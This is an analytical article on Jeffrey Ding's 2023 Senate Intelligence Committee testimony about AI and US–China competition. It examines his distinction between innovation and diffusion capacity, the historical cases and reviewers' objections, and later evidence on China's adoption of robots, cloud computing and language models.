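# Jeffrey Ding's 2023 Senate testimony on AI and US–China competition

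## The hearing, its witnesses and the terms of Ding's argument

On September 19, 2023, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, testified to the United States Senate Select Committee on Intelligence about artificial intelligence and the rivalry between the United States and China. Ding told the senators that a country's ability to put breakthroughs to use across its whole economy matters more than whether it makes the next one, and he judged China to be far behind in that ability. He said most assessments of technological leadership wrongly focus on which country will make the next breakthrough.

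The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, oversees the American intelligence agencies. It does much of its work in closed session but held this hearing in public. Fourteen senators attended, and the session lasted two and a quarter hours. The committee's official record, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024, S. Hrg. 118-118), contains the transcript and the witnesses' written statements.

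### What the senators wanted to know

Three events of the previous year had put AI and China on the agenda. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. A month later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write text and code. Then in July 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. (Speakers at the hearing called such models "open source".)

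Washington's chip rules were meant to make advanced AI expensive for China, but Meta, an American company, was giving away a capable model, Llama. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the committee, said that in November 2022 the cost of entry had seemed so high that only China or companies on the scale of Microsoft and Google could pay it. Less than a year later, he said, the head of the White House science office was suggesting that Meta's releases had cut that cost to pennies on the dollar.

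Congress held several other hearings on AI and related technology that month. The Senate Energy Committee held one on AI and competitiveness on September 7, which PBS NewsHour carried live (*Senate committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence and U.S. competitiveness*, 2023). Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, counted two more Senate hearings on September 12, the day before the first of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI forums. Allen (2023) testified on advanced technology and national security before a Homeland Security subcommittee on the same day Ding spoke (*Advanced Technology*).

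Warner wanted to know how close the leading Chinese laboratories were to the frontier, which contracting and technical barriers kept American agencies from using AI well, and where the models fell short of the claims made for them. He also worried that companies that published trained models were helping foreign militaries and spy services as well as start-ups and hobbyists. He hoped Ding in particular would explain what China was actually doing.

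Marco Rubio, the Florida Republican who served as vice chairman, arrived late and spoke after the witnesses. His main concern was whether the United States could safely limit AI if an adversary did not. During questions, he added that an AI system does not have to be state-of-the-art to influence a government's decision to go to war. This is hard to reconcile with Ding's argument, because if one ministry's flawed model can push a leader towards an invasion, it matters little whether the country as a whole is good at inventing AI or good at adopting it.

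### The three witnesses

Benjamin Jensen, who spoke first, was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and a professor at Marine Corps University. In *Addressing the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jensen (2023) argued that people, bureaucracy and data infrastructure turn an algorithm into an advantage. An analyst with no training in statistics cannot explain why a model is wrong, and an agency that will not share its data leaves the models it has bought without enough data.

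Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) argued that openly released models should become a common platform, as open software had for the internet, on which companies could build their own products. He expected American developers to improve such models faster than adversaries could build on them. Meta had released Llama 2 two months earlier and had an obvious interest in this view.

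Neither Jensen nor LeCun was there mainly to talk about China. Jensen's argument resembled Ding's on a smaller scale, since both men held that owning a technology is worth little to an organisation that cannot absorb it. During the questions, LeCun praised Ding's argument and used it to support open platforms, but Ding was reluctant to apply it that way to the most powerful models.

### Ding's work before the hearing

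Ding had been making a version of this case for at least four years. While writing a doctorate at Oxford, he led research on China at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) reported for Fortune that Ding considered China's AI prowess exaggerated, when conventional wisdom placed the country close to first. In a later interview, Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding called this overestimation a consistent misconception in the field. He traced part of it to July 2017, when Beijing made AI a strategic priority in a national development plan.

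Much of Ding's standing in Washington came from ChinAI, a weekly newsletter in which he publishes translations of Chinese writing about AI. Warner called it influential when introducing him. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, introduced Ding in 2019 as the author of a newsletter with more than 4,000 subscribers. The commission's *Jeffrey Ding* (2023) lists more than 12,000. Ding's Senate testimony cites two issues of the newsletter for his claim that smaller Chinese businesses could not yet use large language models cheaply.

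Ding had testified to that commission twice, in June 2019 on China's pursuit of AI and in February 2023 on how China educates its workforce. The February statement, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023), is close to a first draft of the Senate one. Its opening paragraph reappears word for word in September, including a sentence on the pivotal role of Chinese education reform, which the Senate version hardly mentions again. The country rankings are the same, and the recommendations are nearly the same. Both statements draw on an article Ding published in the *Review of International Political Economy*. The main addition in September was a section on Chinese language models. Most of the testimony is therefore a general argument about science and technology that Ding had developed before he applied it to the systems the senators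 had in mind.

### The terms

In his written statement to the Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) bases his entire argument on the distinction between a country's *innovation capacity* and its *diffusion capacity*. Innovation capacity is the ability to produce new-to-the-world inventions, and diffusion capacity is the ability to spread and adopt inventions across the economy, wherever they were made.

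A country whose engineers design the first computers, for example, has innovation capacity, while one whose banks, clinics, warehouses and farms all run on computers has diffusion capacity, even if it imported every machine. If a country has superb computer laboratories but most of its firms still keep their accounts on paper, its diffusion capacity trails well behind its innovation capacity. Ding calls this a *diffusion deficit*. The reverse is a diffusion surplus.

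The computer is also a *general-purpose technology*, one that can raise output in most industries. Ding put AI in this class, along with electricity. At the hearing he contrasted AI with cars and even clean energy, where adoption across the economy is less of an issue. His argument depends heavily on this classification, because if AI turned out to matter mainly in a few sectors, or mainly in weapons and intelligence, a country could benefit greatly from it despite poor diffusion capacity.

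Ding accepted that a country's capacity to innovate and its capacity to diffuse innovations are linked. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and foreigners often struggle to copy a technique without its developers' unwritten know-how. In many cases, he wrote, there is little gap between the two capacities. A diffusion deficit is an exception, so the claim that a given country has one needs evidence.

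Questions from two senators led Ding to clarify his argument. Angus King of Maine offered the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as an example of a technology lifting a great power. Ding agreed at first, but then said he was thinking less of single achievements than of who can spread something like electricity at scale. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked whether a country should want the fastest possible diffusion or the best rate of diffusion. Ding agreed that the two differ, because a country might rush out an unsafe technology, provoke a backlash and end up with less adoption than a slower country. He therefore thought sensible regulation could help diffusion in the long run. Diffusion capacity in this sense is about how far a technology eventually spreads, and a quick start is only weak evidence of it.

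### The spoken and the written statement

Ding submitted eight pages and spoke for a few minutes. The spoken version made three points, in this order.

1. AI affects national security mainly through productivity growth, the rise over time in what an economy produces from the same labour and capital. The country that sustains faster growth than its rivals gains power, so diffusion capacity deserves more attention than it gets.
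2. China has a diffusion deficit. As evidence Ding cited its slow adoption of earlier digital technologies and its small number of universities able to train ordinary AI engineers.
3. Chinese large language models trailed American ones, even on prompts in Chinese. Ding blamed reliance on Western breakthroughs, censorship and a shortage of computing power.

Ding closed by advising calm and cautioning against overhyping China's AI capabilities. He cited a 1969 CIA assessment of Soviet technology as a precedent for taking a sober view of a rival.

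The two versions of the testimony differ in ways that matter to anyone quoting it. The table also includes the February statement to the commission. The Global Innovation Index in the table is the World Intellectual Property Organization's yearly ranking of countries. Ding re-sorted its indicators into those that measure innovation and those that measure diffusion.

| | Written, February 2023 | Written, September 2023 | Spoken, September 2023 |
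|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and diffusion capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caveat about military power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Global Innovation Index averages | Yes | Yes | No |
| China's spending on education | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese large language models | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1969 CIA assessment | No | No | Yes |
| Policy recommendations | Three | Three | One of the three |

The most serious of these differences is that Ding left a caveat out of his spoken testimony. He had written at the outset that his testimony was especially relevant to economic competition and less relevant to other ways AI might affect national security. He granted that it may be right to look at innovation first when considering prestige, control of supply chains and military power. But he told the intelligence committee that productivity growth was "the main driver and the main vector" of AI's effect on national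 security. A senator who only listened therefore heard a bolder claim, without the exception that most concerned the committee.

Ding still addressed the military question in his written caveat, noting that an armed force may be the first to field an advanced system but fail to spread it through its branches and units. He returned to the idea when Mike Rounds of South Dakota asked about autonomous weapons. Ding said that, to the best of his knowledge, no leading military was yet using the newest deep-learning methods at scale, which left some time to work out the risks.

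Only the written versions include a smaller piece of evidence, a word count that Ding adapted to each audience. In February he noted that the commission's latest annual report used "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. In September he noted that a 2022 report by the Senate committee mentioned "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times and never mentioned diffusion or adoption. The second count is weaker evidence because the committee's report assessed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which works to protect secrets from foreign spies. There is little reason for a report on guarding inventions to discuss how fast small firms adopt them.

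### Press coverage

Reporters interested in China led with Ding's testimony. Delaney wrote in the South China Morning Post article *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears* that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to deploy AI. He also covered another hearing that day, where Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was asked about a new Huawei phone. She said there was no evidence that China could make the relevant class of chip "at scale". Her point resembled Ding's distinction between achieving something once and achieving it widely.

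Other accounts of the hearing emphasised other witnesses. MeriTalk's *Senate Intel Hears AI Development Workforce Strategies*, written for people who work in government technology, covers Jensen and LeCun at length and does not mention Ding. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing* (2023), puts LeCun first.

The fullest report of Ding's evidence came from the security news site DataBreachToday. *Expert* (Novinson, 2023) opened with the advice to keep calm, then covered the diffusion deficit, the university counts and the weakness of Chinese models. Novinson also wrote that China's "authoritarian regime" struggles to drive adoption, but Ding had not offered that explanation. He named censorship as a handicap for Chinese language models, but the factors he listed as helping a country adopt technology included institutions for technology transfer, openness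 to trade and human capital. When Rubio asked about the dangers of AI in authoritarian states, Ding described China's decent safety record in nuclear power and aviation as a puzzle worth studying.

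## Why Ding says spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Ding's testimony rests on a theory of how countries become powerful. When a general-purpose technology appears, countries that work it into their factories, offices and farms more thoroughly than others have faster productivity growth for decades. Their economies outgrow their rivals', and the extra wealth pays for armies, alliances and influence abroad. In this theory, where the technology was invented matters only as far as it helps with adoption.

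Ding set out the theory most fully in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. His testimony draws on his journal article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024). In the book, he argues against the older leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, as Germany dominated chemicals before the First World War.

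### From an invention to a great power

Not every important invention is a general-purpose technology. Ding defined the term by three characteristics in an interview with The Wire China. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews in the journal Asia Policy, restates them: the technology keeps improving, it has uses in many industries, and it works together with other advances.

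Electricity had all three, and its history shows why the gains take so long. Factory owners benefited little at first, when they simply replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The larger gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took new buildings, new habits and many engineers.

Ding's main explanation for why some countries adopt a technology more widely than others is their supply of engineers. He calls the schools and training systems that produce engineers "skill infrastructure". During Britain's Industrial Revolution, these included mechanics' institutes, which held lectures at night, and in the computer age they included university degrees in computer science. Ding argues in his response to the reviewers that these different institutions all broadened ordinary engineering knowledge.

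Ding told Senator King that a general-purpose technology takes decades to affect productivity, according to the transcript published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom came in the 1990s. Small differences in growth add up over such long periods. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year in one economy and 1 percent in its rival, the first economy's productivity will rise by about a third relative to the second's in thirty years.

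In his testimony, Ding argues least for the last step, from wealth to power, for which he cites the historian Paul Kennedy. Ding told the senators that the United States became the leading economic power in the late 19th century and only later turned that position into military and geopolitical leadership. Two of the book's reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, reply that the countries best at spreading technology have not always come to dominate others. Diffusion may be necessary for dominance but not sufficient.

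King raised another way this process could fail when he observed that one person's productivity is another person's job loss. Ding deferred to economists on the size of the losses, but conceded that losses severe enough to divide a country could become a national security problem.

### How well economic research supports the theory

In many countries, as Ding acknowledged, the ability to invent technologies and the ability to spread them go together. They differ most clearly when a country can easily use what others have invented. A latecomer can even overtake the pioneer because it has no older equipment to write off. Many countries, for instance, built mobile phone networks without first running telephone lines to most homes.

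Ding's written statement attributes 93 percent of the increase in rich countries' total factor productivity to knowledge from abroad. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital cannot explain. If that estimate is right, even advanced economies get most of their productivity growth from ideas developed elsewhere. The estimate comes from *Technology spillover through trade and TFP convergence* (Madsen, 2007), which used 135 years of data from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Madsen tested only one channel, so the 93 percent refers to knowledge that countries gained through trade.

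Other economists have found a smaller role for trade. Unel (2006), in *R&D Spillovers Through Trade in a Panel of OECD Industries*, found that domestic research and development (R&D) contributed most to productivity growth from 1973 to 1994. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping The Two Faces Of R&D*, studied industries in 13 OECD countries from 1970 and also found that trade mattered less. Both studies cover much shorter periods than Madsen's, so they do not refute Madsen's estimate for the whole century, but they are a reason to quote it with care.

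Griffith and colleagues found that R&D both produces inventions and helps firms learn from inventions made elsewhere. This also complicates Ding's argument. He counts R&D spending as a measure of innovation capacity, but on this evidence a country that spends heavily on R&D is also building its diffusion capacity. The 93 percent figure is limited too, because it concerns knowledge crossing borders. A country could import a great deal of technology and still fail to spread it beyond a few large firms.

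Ding also cites a 2011 study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos that bears more directly on how to measure diffusion. Alexopoulos counted new books about technology in the United States, reasoning that publishers bring out manuals when a technology is reaching its users. These counts tracked later changes in productivity better than patents or R&D intensity did. Patents are a less direct sign of use, because a patent may protect something that nobody ever makes. However, the study follows only one country over time, so it cannot show that countries with good diffusion outgrow countries with many patents.

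The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri address that question more directly by separating when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there go on to use it. A country's first tractor, for example, counts as an arrival but adds almost nothing to the harvest. Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in arrival dates but fell further behind in intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri attribute the widening income gap of the 20th century to this gap in use. Of the studies Ding cites, this one best supports his theory, although it compares rich countries with poor ones and his theory is about rival great powers.

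### The United States and the Soviet Union

Ding's article tests the theory on two countries whose record of invention was a poor guide to their later growth.

In the late 19th century, the United States was weak in science but strong in chemical engineering. No American won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry until 1914, by which time five Germans had. But the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started a degree course in chemical engineering in 1888, and chemical engineers came to treat any plant as a series of common steps, such as distilling, filtering and drying. An engineer who had learned those steps in an oil refinery could use them in a paper mill. Although Germans made the celebrated discoveries, American firms spread basic chemical processes across more industries. Machine tools and interchangeable parts also spread widely through American factories. In Ding's terms, the United States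 had a diffusion surplus.

The United States also had a vast home market, plentiful coal and oil, and millions of immigrants, any of which could have raised its growth. The case shows that a country can take the economic lead with second-rate science, but these other advantages make it weaker evidence that diffusion was the reason.

The Soviet Union could invent new technologies but was slow to spread them. It put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, and many Western observers expected it to overtake the United States in technology. Ding's example is continuous casting, in which a mill pours molten steel into an open-ended mould and draws it out as one long strand. The older method produces separate ingots that the mill has to reheat and roll, which wastes fuel and metal. Soviet engineers helped pioneer continuous casting, but in 1980 Soviet mills used it for only 10.7 percent of their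 steel, while Japanese mills used it for 59 percent. Soviet plant managers had output quotas to meet and no competitors, so they had little reason to stop a working line to install new equipment.

The choice of Japan as the comparison makes the Soviet lag look large, however. American mills used continuous casting for only about a fifth of their steel in 1980, so the United States was much closer to the Soviet Union than to Japan. Continuous casting is also used in only one industry, so the figures illustrate a Soviet difficulty with adoption but cannot show how well any of these countries spread a general-purpose technology.

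At the hearing, Ding mentioned a 1969 CIA assessment, written before anyone knew how the Cold War would end. He told the committee that its analysts went against the prevailing view and concluded that the American lead over the Soviet Union was growing because the United States had better ways of spreading technology. The assessment shows that analysts can study diffusion during a rivalry and reach a sound judgement. However, Ding picked this report with hindsight from the agency's large output, and after the Cold War critics accused the CIA of having greatly overestimated the Soviet economy.

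In an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology, Ding discussed how decentralised systems helped America win the Cold War. Firms in such a system can try new methods without waiting for a ministry's approval.

### Does the theory apply to military power?

Ding's written statement makes an exception for military power, and his spoken remarks did not. Questions from two senators showed why the exception matters.

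Ding did not dispute Rubio's point that a mediocre AI system could still lead a government into war. He replied that democracies have accidents too, citing an American warship with the Aegis combat system that shot down an Iranian airliner. (He placed this in the 1990s, but it happened in July 1988 and killed 290 people.) He recommended keeping a human in the loop whenever the United States uses AI for intelligence and surveillance. The advice is sensible but has nothing to do with which country is better at diffusion.

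Rounds described weapons already in use, such as ship defences that react faster than a human could and the loitering munitions that Azerbaijan used successfully against Armenia in 2020. These munitions are drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Ding, who held that armed forces were adopting AI slowly, discounted the loitering munitions because, as far as he knew, they did not use the latest deep-learning methods and counted as AI only under a very loose definition.

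That reply does not fully answer the point. Azerbaijan bought its drones from Israel and gained an advantage on the battlefield without inventing the technology or spreading it through its own economy. Jensen had also just told Rounds that non-profit groups and technology workers in Ukraine were retraining image-recognition models on fresh drone footage during the war, which suggests that militaries can adopt technology quickly when soldiers need it badly enough.

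Some historical evidence supports Ding's view. In a 2023 article that the written statement cites, Ding and Allan Dafoe argued that electricity changed armed forces broadly but slowly, and that it favoured those backed by a strong electrical industry. CSIS, Jensen's think tank, notes that the American military adopted electricity and computers decades earlier for some uses than for others. It expects AI to follow a similar course, though perhaps a faster one. This uneven pattern fits the written statement better than the spoken one, because a few early military uses could matter a great deal long before AI changes the whole force or the whole economy.

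### What reviewers of the book objected to

The Asia Policy roundtable of October 2025 contains four reviews and a response from Ding. All the reviewers thought scholars should pay more attention to diffusion, and their criticisms concern its implications.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, objects that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can be sure which new technology will become general-purpose. If green technology proves more pervasive than AI, a country may need different institutions to spread it. Ding concedes that forecasts are imperfect but says researchers have ways to make them. One method counts the technical fields covered by patents that use a technology's vocabulary. Ding considers patents a poor guide to productivity growth, but this method uses them to measure a technology's breadth rather than a country's strength.

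Drezner also doubts that politicians can use a theory whose results take decades to appear, since few of them plan that far ahead. Ding answers that leaders can at least use it to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He adds that his job was to find out how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, and that applying the answer is up to policymakers.

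A more serious complaint is that the book leaves out politics. Drezner notes that new technology creates winners and losers. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes block a technology deliberately, citing efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to hold back renewable energy. They also want Ding to specify in advance which training institutions work, because otherwise he risks calling a system effective just because diffusion happened. Ding accepts that he has not done this. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to changing demand for skills, and that diffusion policies lack strong lobbies because their benefits are spread thinly. These ideas need further research before they amount to an answer.

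David Kang of the University of Southern California challenges the book's account of Japan. Ding argues that Japan dominated consumer electronics but failed to overtake the United States because computers spread more widely through the American economy. Kang thinks Japan's population was too small. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the size of the American economy with about a quarter of the output per person.

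Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer to matching the United States than Kang acknowledges. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. He puts China's total output today at around 65 percent, with a wider gap in efficiency. Ding had also said in a podcast interview with EIG (2024) that the productivity gap between rival great powers used to be much smaller.

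This reply does not answer another of Kang's points. Ding's own book attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising total factor productivity. That growth reflects how fast China was catching up, while Ding's figures measure only how far it still has to go. A country that was bad at absorbing technology is unlikely to have grown that way. China may have lost the ability since, or it may be good at catching up in older technologies but poor at spreading newer ones, and Ding would need to show which.

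Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, asks who decides that a country has adopted a technology successfully. Systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy, and officials have reasons to overstate their progress. Seow also thinks that maintaining a technology matters as much as spreading it. Ding agrees that the question is worth asking, but he mostly discusses how to identify general-purpose technologies and says little about how to measure their use, which matters a great deal for any claim that one country trails another in adoption.

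### If AI spreads quickly or improves itself

Ding's theory gives little weight to inventing a technology first, partly because it assumes that new technologies take a long time to transform an economy. If that takes thirty years, rivals have time to copy the technology, and a head start of a year or two hardly matters. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate, "turning its own self-replication into the crucial driver of diffusion". Ding does not address this question in his response.

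Faster adoption would not by itself favour the inventing country. If firms everywhere could put a new model to work within months, the country with the most capable users might still gain the most. The inventing country would benefit if it kept its best systems at home or gave domestic firms access first. Ding also explains differences between countries by whether they have large numbers of average engineers to adapt a technology to each industry. AI could weaken that explanation, because a country would need fewer of these engineers if AI systems could do the work.

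AI that speeds up AI research is a harder problem for the theory. A laboratory with the best system could use it to build a better one, then use that one to build the next, so a short lead would grow, whereas under Ding's theory it should fade. This could happen even if banks, clinics and farms adopted nothing. Earlier general-purpose technologies sped up their own improvement only to a limited extent. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, for example, but people still had to come up with the ideas.

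Ding could answer that a laboratory breakthrough does nothing for productivity growth until other industries use it. That would defend his claim about long-run economic growth, but it would not help if the leading country could turn its advantage into weapons or intelligence first. His written statement already allows that innovation may matter more for those uses.

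## The evidence that China was slow to adopt new technology

Ding's theory weakens the case for China as a technological superpower only if China has a diffusion deficit. As evidence, he gave the senators a re-sorted version of the Global Innovation Index and figures on computing, factories and universities. Nearly all the data come from 2015 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and none measure how many Chinese firms were using AI. The data are reasonable evidence that Chinese businesses trailed American ones in digital technology around 2018, but weak evidence about the situation in 2026.

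### Re-sorting the Global Innovation Index

The 2020 index ranked 131 economies on 80 indicators and put China 14th overall and the United States third. Ding used selected indicators rather than the overall ranking. He treated some as measures of innovation capacity, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and others as measures of diffusion capacity, such as the links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rank across the indicators in each group.

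| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| Gap between them | 1.9 | 20.3 | |

China and the United States rank almost level on innovation, but China ranks about 20 places lower on diffusion. The United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so by these figures it has a diffusion deficit too, though a smaller one. Ding does not discuss this in his written statement.

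The choice of indicators probably explains part of both drops. A large country has more universities and firms, so its best three tend to be better, but size gives it no such advantage on measures of how common something is across a whole economy. This effect cannot explain why China drops more than twice as far as the United States, but income might explain part of China's deficit. China is a middle-income country, and poorer countries usually have less technology in use per person.

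Averaging ranks also ignores how far apart countries are, and a gap of ten places in the middle of a table can represent a trivial difference. The Economist article *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025) cites Ding's estimate as placing China "the world's 14th", but 13.8 is China's average rank across the indicators, not its position among countries. A country that came first on half the indicators and 27th on the rest would average 14th, and it might still rank first overall.

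Ding's own judgement matters a great deal here. He had to decide which indicators to leave out and how to sort the rest, because the index covers subjects as remote from his question as film production and the cost of dismissing workers. Griffith and colleagues' findings suggest that research spending could reasonably go in either group. The indicator for links between businesses and universities comes from a survey of executives' opinions.

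By 2025 China had risen to tenth in the overall index, while the United States was still third. The overall rank does not show whether China improved at inventing technology or at spreading it. Finding out would require repeating Ding's sorting with the new data.

### Internet access, cloud computing and robots

Ding also cited an index from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications. He wrote that China ranked 83rd in access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. The agency's *Measuring the Information Society Report 2017* (2017) ranks China 80th and the United States 16th for 2017, and China 83rd and the United States 15th for 2016. Ding seems to have compared China's 2016 rank with America's 2017 rank. The gap was 68 places in 2016 and 64 in 2017, so the mismatch makes little difference.

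A bigger problem is that the index measures almost nothing about businesses. It covers things like telephone lines, mobile subscriptions, households with a computer, and schooling. Belarus ranked 32nd, 15 places above Italy, but few people would conclude that Belarusian industry adopted new technology faster. China was also improving fast. Its score for use rose from 4.63 to 5.27 out of ten in one year, while the American score rose from 7.56 to 7.67.

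The agency stopped publishing the index after 2017 and relaunched it in 2023 with a different method, so later ranks can't be compared with the one Ding cited. Internet use, a rough indicator of the change since then, rose from 53 percent of the population at the end of 2016 to 79 percent at the end of 2024, according to China's official internet registry.

Ding's figure for cloud computing is more relevant because it concerns firms. Cloud computing means renting computing power and software over the internet, which is how most businesses access AI models. Ding wrote that American firms averaged an adoption rate of over 85 percent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. He called the source "an influential index" without naming it, so readers cannot check what counts as adoption, or whether a firm that only keeps its email online counts the same as one that plans all its production there.

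In his February statement to the U.S.-China commission, Ding had listed cloud computing, robots, smart sensors and industrial software as technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt, but he gave no figure for cloud computing. He cited three Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. One came from the research institute of Alibaba, which is China's largest seller of cloud services and had a commercial reason to tell Chinese firms that they were behind.

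The claim was already doubtful for robots when Ding testified. In December 2022 the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reported that China had passed the United States in robots per factory worker, with 322 per 10,000 workers compared with 274 in the United States. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 robots, more than half the world total, and American factories installed about 34,000.

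The federation's ratio may overstate China's robot density, though, because it implied fewer than 40 million Chinese factory workers. By broader counts, China has 100 million or more, which would put its two million robots in 2024 at about 200 per 10,000 workers, compared with about 300 in the United States. Per worker, the two countries were installing new robots at a similar rate. China is no longer slow to buy robots, but its lead in robots per worker depends on who counts as a factory worker.

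Software may be a more lasting weakness. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the same commission, notes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. If firms are equally reluctant, that would help explain why industrial software spread slowly even as factories installed many machines.

Ding conceded that China had succeeded with mobile payments and high-speed rail, but he said these were not typical. Neither required thousands of firms to reorganise their work. A shopkeeper can take mobile payments with a phone and a printed code, and a state railway can build a network on government orders.

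The list of successes is longer now. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, a transcript of a January 2026 panel, Yutong Zhang of the Chinese company Moonshot AI names electric vehicles, solar power, smartphones and autonomous driving as technologies that China embraced early. Ding can answer that these are not general-purpose technologies, but then Drezner's objection applies, because Ding could dismiss any Chinese success on those grounds unless he says in advance which technologies count.

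### Universities and engineers

A large supply of ordinary engineers is central to Ding's theory, so he tried to count the universities that could train them. He included a university if at least one of its researchers had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones met this standard. China's total is surprisingly small, given that the standard is very low and the country has more than 1,200 universities that award bachelor's degrees.

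Ding's choice of test is also odd, because conference papers are a sign of innovation capacity, and he warns against using such signs to judge how well a country spreads technology. A college whose staff never publish at these conferences may still train engineers who can install a working AI system in a warehouse. The data came from CSRankings, a website that relies on volunteers to list each university's staff, so a department that nobody has listed cannot qualify. The count also gives a university with thousands of computing students the same weight as one with fifty.

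A study that Ding cites only in a footnote is stronger evidence. In 2019 Prashant Loyalka and colleagues reported that final-year students in the United States did much better on their computer science test than those in China, India and Russia. This supports Ding's warning that China's large number of graduates is a poor measure of their skills, although the students tested finished their degrees before Chinese universities expanded their teaching of AI.

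China's education ministry approved an AI degree in 2018, and universities quickly adopted it. In a February 2021 survey of people working in or studying computer vision, 7 percent had taken the new degree. Ding told the commission in February 2023 that it was too early for firm conclusions about these efforts, but he left that caution out of his Senate statement seven months later.

Ding's last indicator was the number of AI papers co-written by researchers in companies and universities. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many as China. He added that China's state news agency had listed weak exchange between universities and industry as one of the country's five main shortcomings in AI talent. Joint papers are a reasonable sign that ideas move between laboratories and companies, but the companies that publish research are rarely the small manufacturers and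 shops that Ding says matter most.

Ding also cited America's long lead in AI conference papers to dismiss reports that China had overtaken it in elite research. That lead has become harder to rely on. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April, said as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, the leading conference, were Chinese in 2022.

### AI Plus and surveys of firms

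In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Luong describes widespread adoption as its central organising principle. At Davos, Gong Ke of Nankai University said the document never mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The plan aims for more than 70 percent take-up of AI agents and "intelligent terminals" by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for their users.)

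These targets are less demanding than they sound. Intelligent terminals include phones, computers and cars with AI built in, so China could make a lot of progress toward the targets as people replace their phones. Workers carrying AI phones would not by itself change how a tractor factory builds tractors. In Comin and Mestieri's terms, the plan's headline numbers come closer to measuring arrival than intensity of use.

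Surveys of firms can rank China and the United States differently depending on how they measure adoption. In 2024 the American software company SAS published a survey of 1,600 decision-makers around the world. In China, 83 percent said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent in the United States. But 24 percent of the Americans said their organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19 percent of the Chinese.

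The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes, found much lower rates of AI use. Fewer than 4 percent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9 percent were by mid-2025. Two surveys of the same country can therefore differ by more than 50 percentage points, so an 18-point gap between China and the United States means little unless the surveys covered similar firms in both countries. The moderator at Davos, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, said 87 percent of Chinese companies planned to increase their AI investment, but investment plans are even weaker evidence of adoption.

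### The implementation gap for small businesses

Ding's only claim about the adoption of large language models was that China had a large "implementation gap", meaning that developers had not yet made the models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses to use. He called this research preliminary. Ding's separate essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, points to the limited adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

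Cost is much less of an obstacle now. Luong compares two models that scored the same on a collection of benchmarks in January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The Chinese government also subsidises access to models. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said at Davos that the cost of using AI in China had been falling for at least 18 months.

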